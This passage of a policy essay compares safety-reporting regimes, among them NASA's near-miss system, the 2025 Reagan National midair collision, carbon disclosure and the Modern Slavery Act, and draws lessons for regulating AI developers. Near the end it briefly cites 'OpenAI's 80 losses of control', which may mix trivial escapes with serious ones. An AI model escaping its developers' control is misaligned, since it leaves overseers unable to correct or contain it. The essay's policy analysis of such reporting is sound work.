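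Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, helps to fund the system, but the space agency NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish anyone. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender. They then remove everything that could identify the sender, destroy the original and add the most useful cases to a public database. If a report reveals a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it.

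The FAA encourages reporting by not fining reporters or suspending their licences over a violation if it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The reporter must also have filed within ten days and have had no violation on record in the past five years. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 alerts, and it says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

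Voluntary reporting in aviation is the best example of people reporting candidly because they are protected, but aviation also has mandatory reporting. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident and of listed serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a narrowly avoided runway collision, even if nobody is hurt. Operators must also preserve the wreckage and records. Voluntary reports cover the many smaller errors that a legal definition would miss.

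NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable", and it cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. The importance of this lack of authority became clear on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Aviation's reporting systems had received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB (Price, 2026). Tracking data showed 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, 348 of them within 500 feet, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

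FAA rules called for a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any. The systems also had no common definition of a close encounter, so early estimates of how many had occurred conflicted. Price told the board that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to evaluate its routes and data regularly as part of the probable cause.

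The mandatory part of the system worked quickly after the crash. The NTSB published two urgent recommendations on March 11, and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts.

### Carbon figures and slavery statements

Since 2013, Britain has required companies listed on its main stock market to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies with similar European ones before and after the change. Their emissions fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, with no significant damage to profit margins.

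The emissions data did not have to come from the annual reports, because the EU's emissions trading scheme already required verified figures for individual plants. This makes the result more trustworthy than the trend in the Toxics Release Inventory. The result also suggests that gathering scattered public information in a prominent place can change behaviour, which is a point in favour of the Hiroshima reports that mostly rearrange published material. Unlike the Hiroshima reports, however, the carbon reports contain a number that readers can compare.

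A reporting law that applies only above a threshold can shift activity to those it exempts, as happened with carbon reporting in the United States. Only large emitters have to report to the federal greenhouse gas programme. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found that power plants covered by the programme cut their emission rates by about 7%, but that companies owning both covered and exempt plants shifted some emissions to the exempt ones.

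The Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement, signed by a director, on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. The Act suggests topics but does not require any of them, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. If a company publishes no statement, the government can ask a court to order one, but it does not seem to have done so. In 2019 an independent review led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss cited an estimate that about 40% of the businesses covered were not complying at all.

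The Act may have made company boards discuss a subject they had ignored, but the statements contain too little comparable information for researchers to test whether it has reduced the number of people working in slavery.

### Which conditions mattered, and whether AI meets them

| Scheme | What companies or staff report | Who checks it | Best-supported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Management practices | Nobody at first; certifiers from 2005 | Fewer accidents, but no faster fall in pollution |
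| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Mostly the company itself | Reported emissions fell, for uncertain reasons |
| Hygiene grades | An inspector's grade | Inspectors on unannounced visits | Higher scores and more attentive customers |
| Aviation near-miss reports | What went wrong, and why | NASA analysts, who can telephone the reporter | Thousands of alerts; accidents prevented unknown |
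| British carbon reporting | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Verifiers, for plants in the EU trading scheme | Emissions about 8% lower |
| Modern Slavery Act | A description of steps taken, if any | Nobody | Statements from perhaps 60% of the businesses covered |

**Comparable measures.** The clearest improvements came where companies had to publish a number or a grade. A tonne of carbon dioxide means the same at every plant and in every year. AI has no such unit for the danger that a model will help someone build a weapon, and a test that challenges one model may be too easy for its successor a few months later. Carbon reporting and the Toxics Release Inventory are therefore weaker precedents for AI, but they still apply to things officials can count, such as incidents or promised tests that a company skipped. The arsenic example applies too, because a bare total like OpenAI's 80 losses of control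 may mix trivial escapes with serious ones.

Restaurant hygiene grades are an imperfect precedent for AI because AI customers are less able to act on what they learn. A diner who sees a C in the window can eat next door, but a business that has built its software around one of a handful of leading models cannot switch so easily. The small number of developers makes oversight easier for regulators, however. Los Angeles County needed about 75,000 hygiene inspections in 2003, whereas an agency overseeing ten developers could read every document they file. Officials would also notice at once if OpenAI published nothing, so the poor compliance seen under the Modern Slavery Act is less likely to recur. But a company can also comply with that Act without saying anything useful, and this risk is greater for AI because readers have so little to measure a safety framework against.

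Responsible Care certification made no measurable difference in the chemical industry, even though outsiders can measure a plant's emissions. Illinois will use a worryingly similar approach for AI, with auditors checking whether developers follow frameworks that the developers wrote themselves. These auditors will have less physical evidence to go on, so the Responsible Care result is a stronger warning for AI than it was for chemicals. Hygiene inspections suggest a better model, because inspectors examine the kitchen rather than the restaurant's cleaning policy. For AI, that would mean letting auditors run their own tests.

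The Washington collision also shows that someone must be responsible for studying the reports. This is even more important for AI because it develops so quickly. The helicopter route stayed dangerous for years, so the FAA had many chances to act on old data, but an agency that takes a year to study an AI incident may be studying a model the company has already replaced.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King argues that effective voluntary programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Like the nuclear companies, frontier developers are few, so they can watch one another more easily. But they compete fiercely and, in the United States, have no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind them, which weakens the nuclear precedent. Responsible Care's success in reducing accidents may carry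 over better, because a spectacular failure at one AI company also damages the others. Developers have much less reason to police harms that are slow or hard to trace.

Catastrophic AI failures may be rare, so regulators can't wait for them to happen before learning what goes wrong. This strengthens the case for collecting reports of near misses, as aviation does. Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are thousands of pilots, but anyone in the AI industry could probably guess which of five laboratories a detailed report came from. Aviation also protects individuals who made honest mistakes, whereas most AI proposals would protect companies. A closer equivalent to aviation's system would let engineers report to a neutral body without fear of dismissal, while still requiring companies to report serious incidents.

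The rarity of severe harm also makes any scheme hard to evaluate. In an earlier draft of their restaurant study, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader wrote that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions for food poisoning, so sound methods can miss even a large effect. Economists were still arguing about the restaurant scheme two decades later, even though food poisoning sends people to hospital every month, so no one will be able to show within a few years that an AI reporting law prevented a catastrophe. Legislators will have to judge such laws by more immediate results, such as how quickly developers fix the faults they report and how often inspectors find faults that developers did not report.
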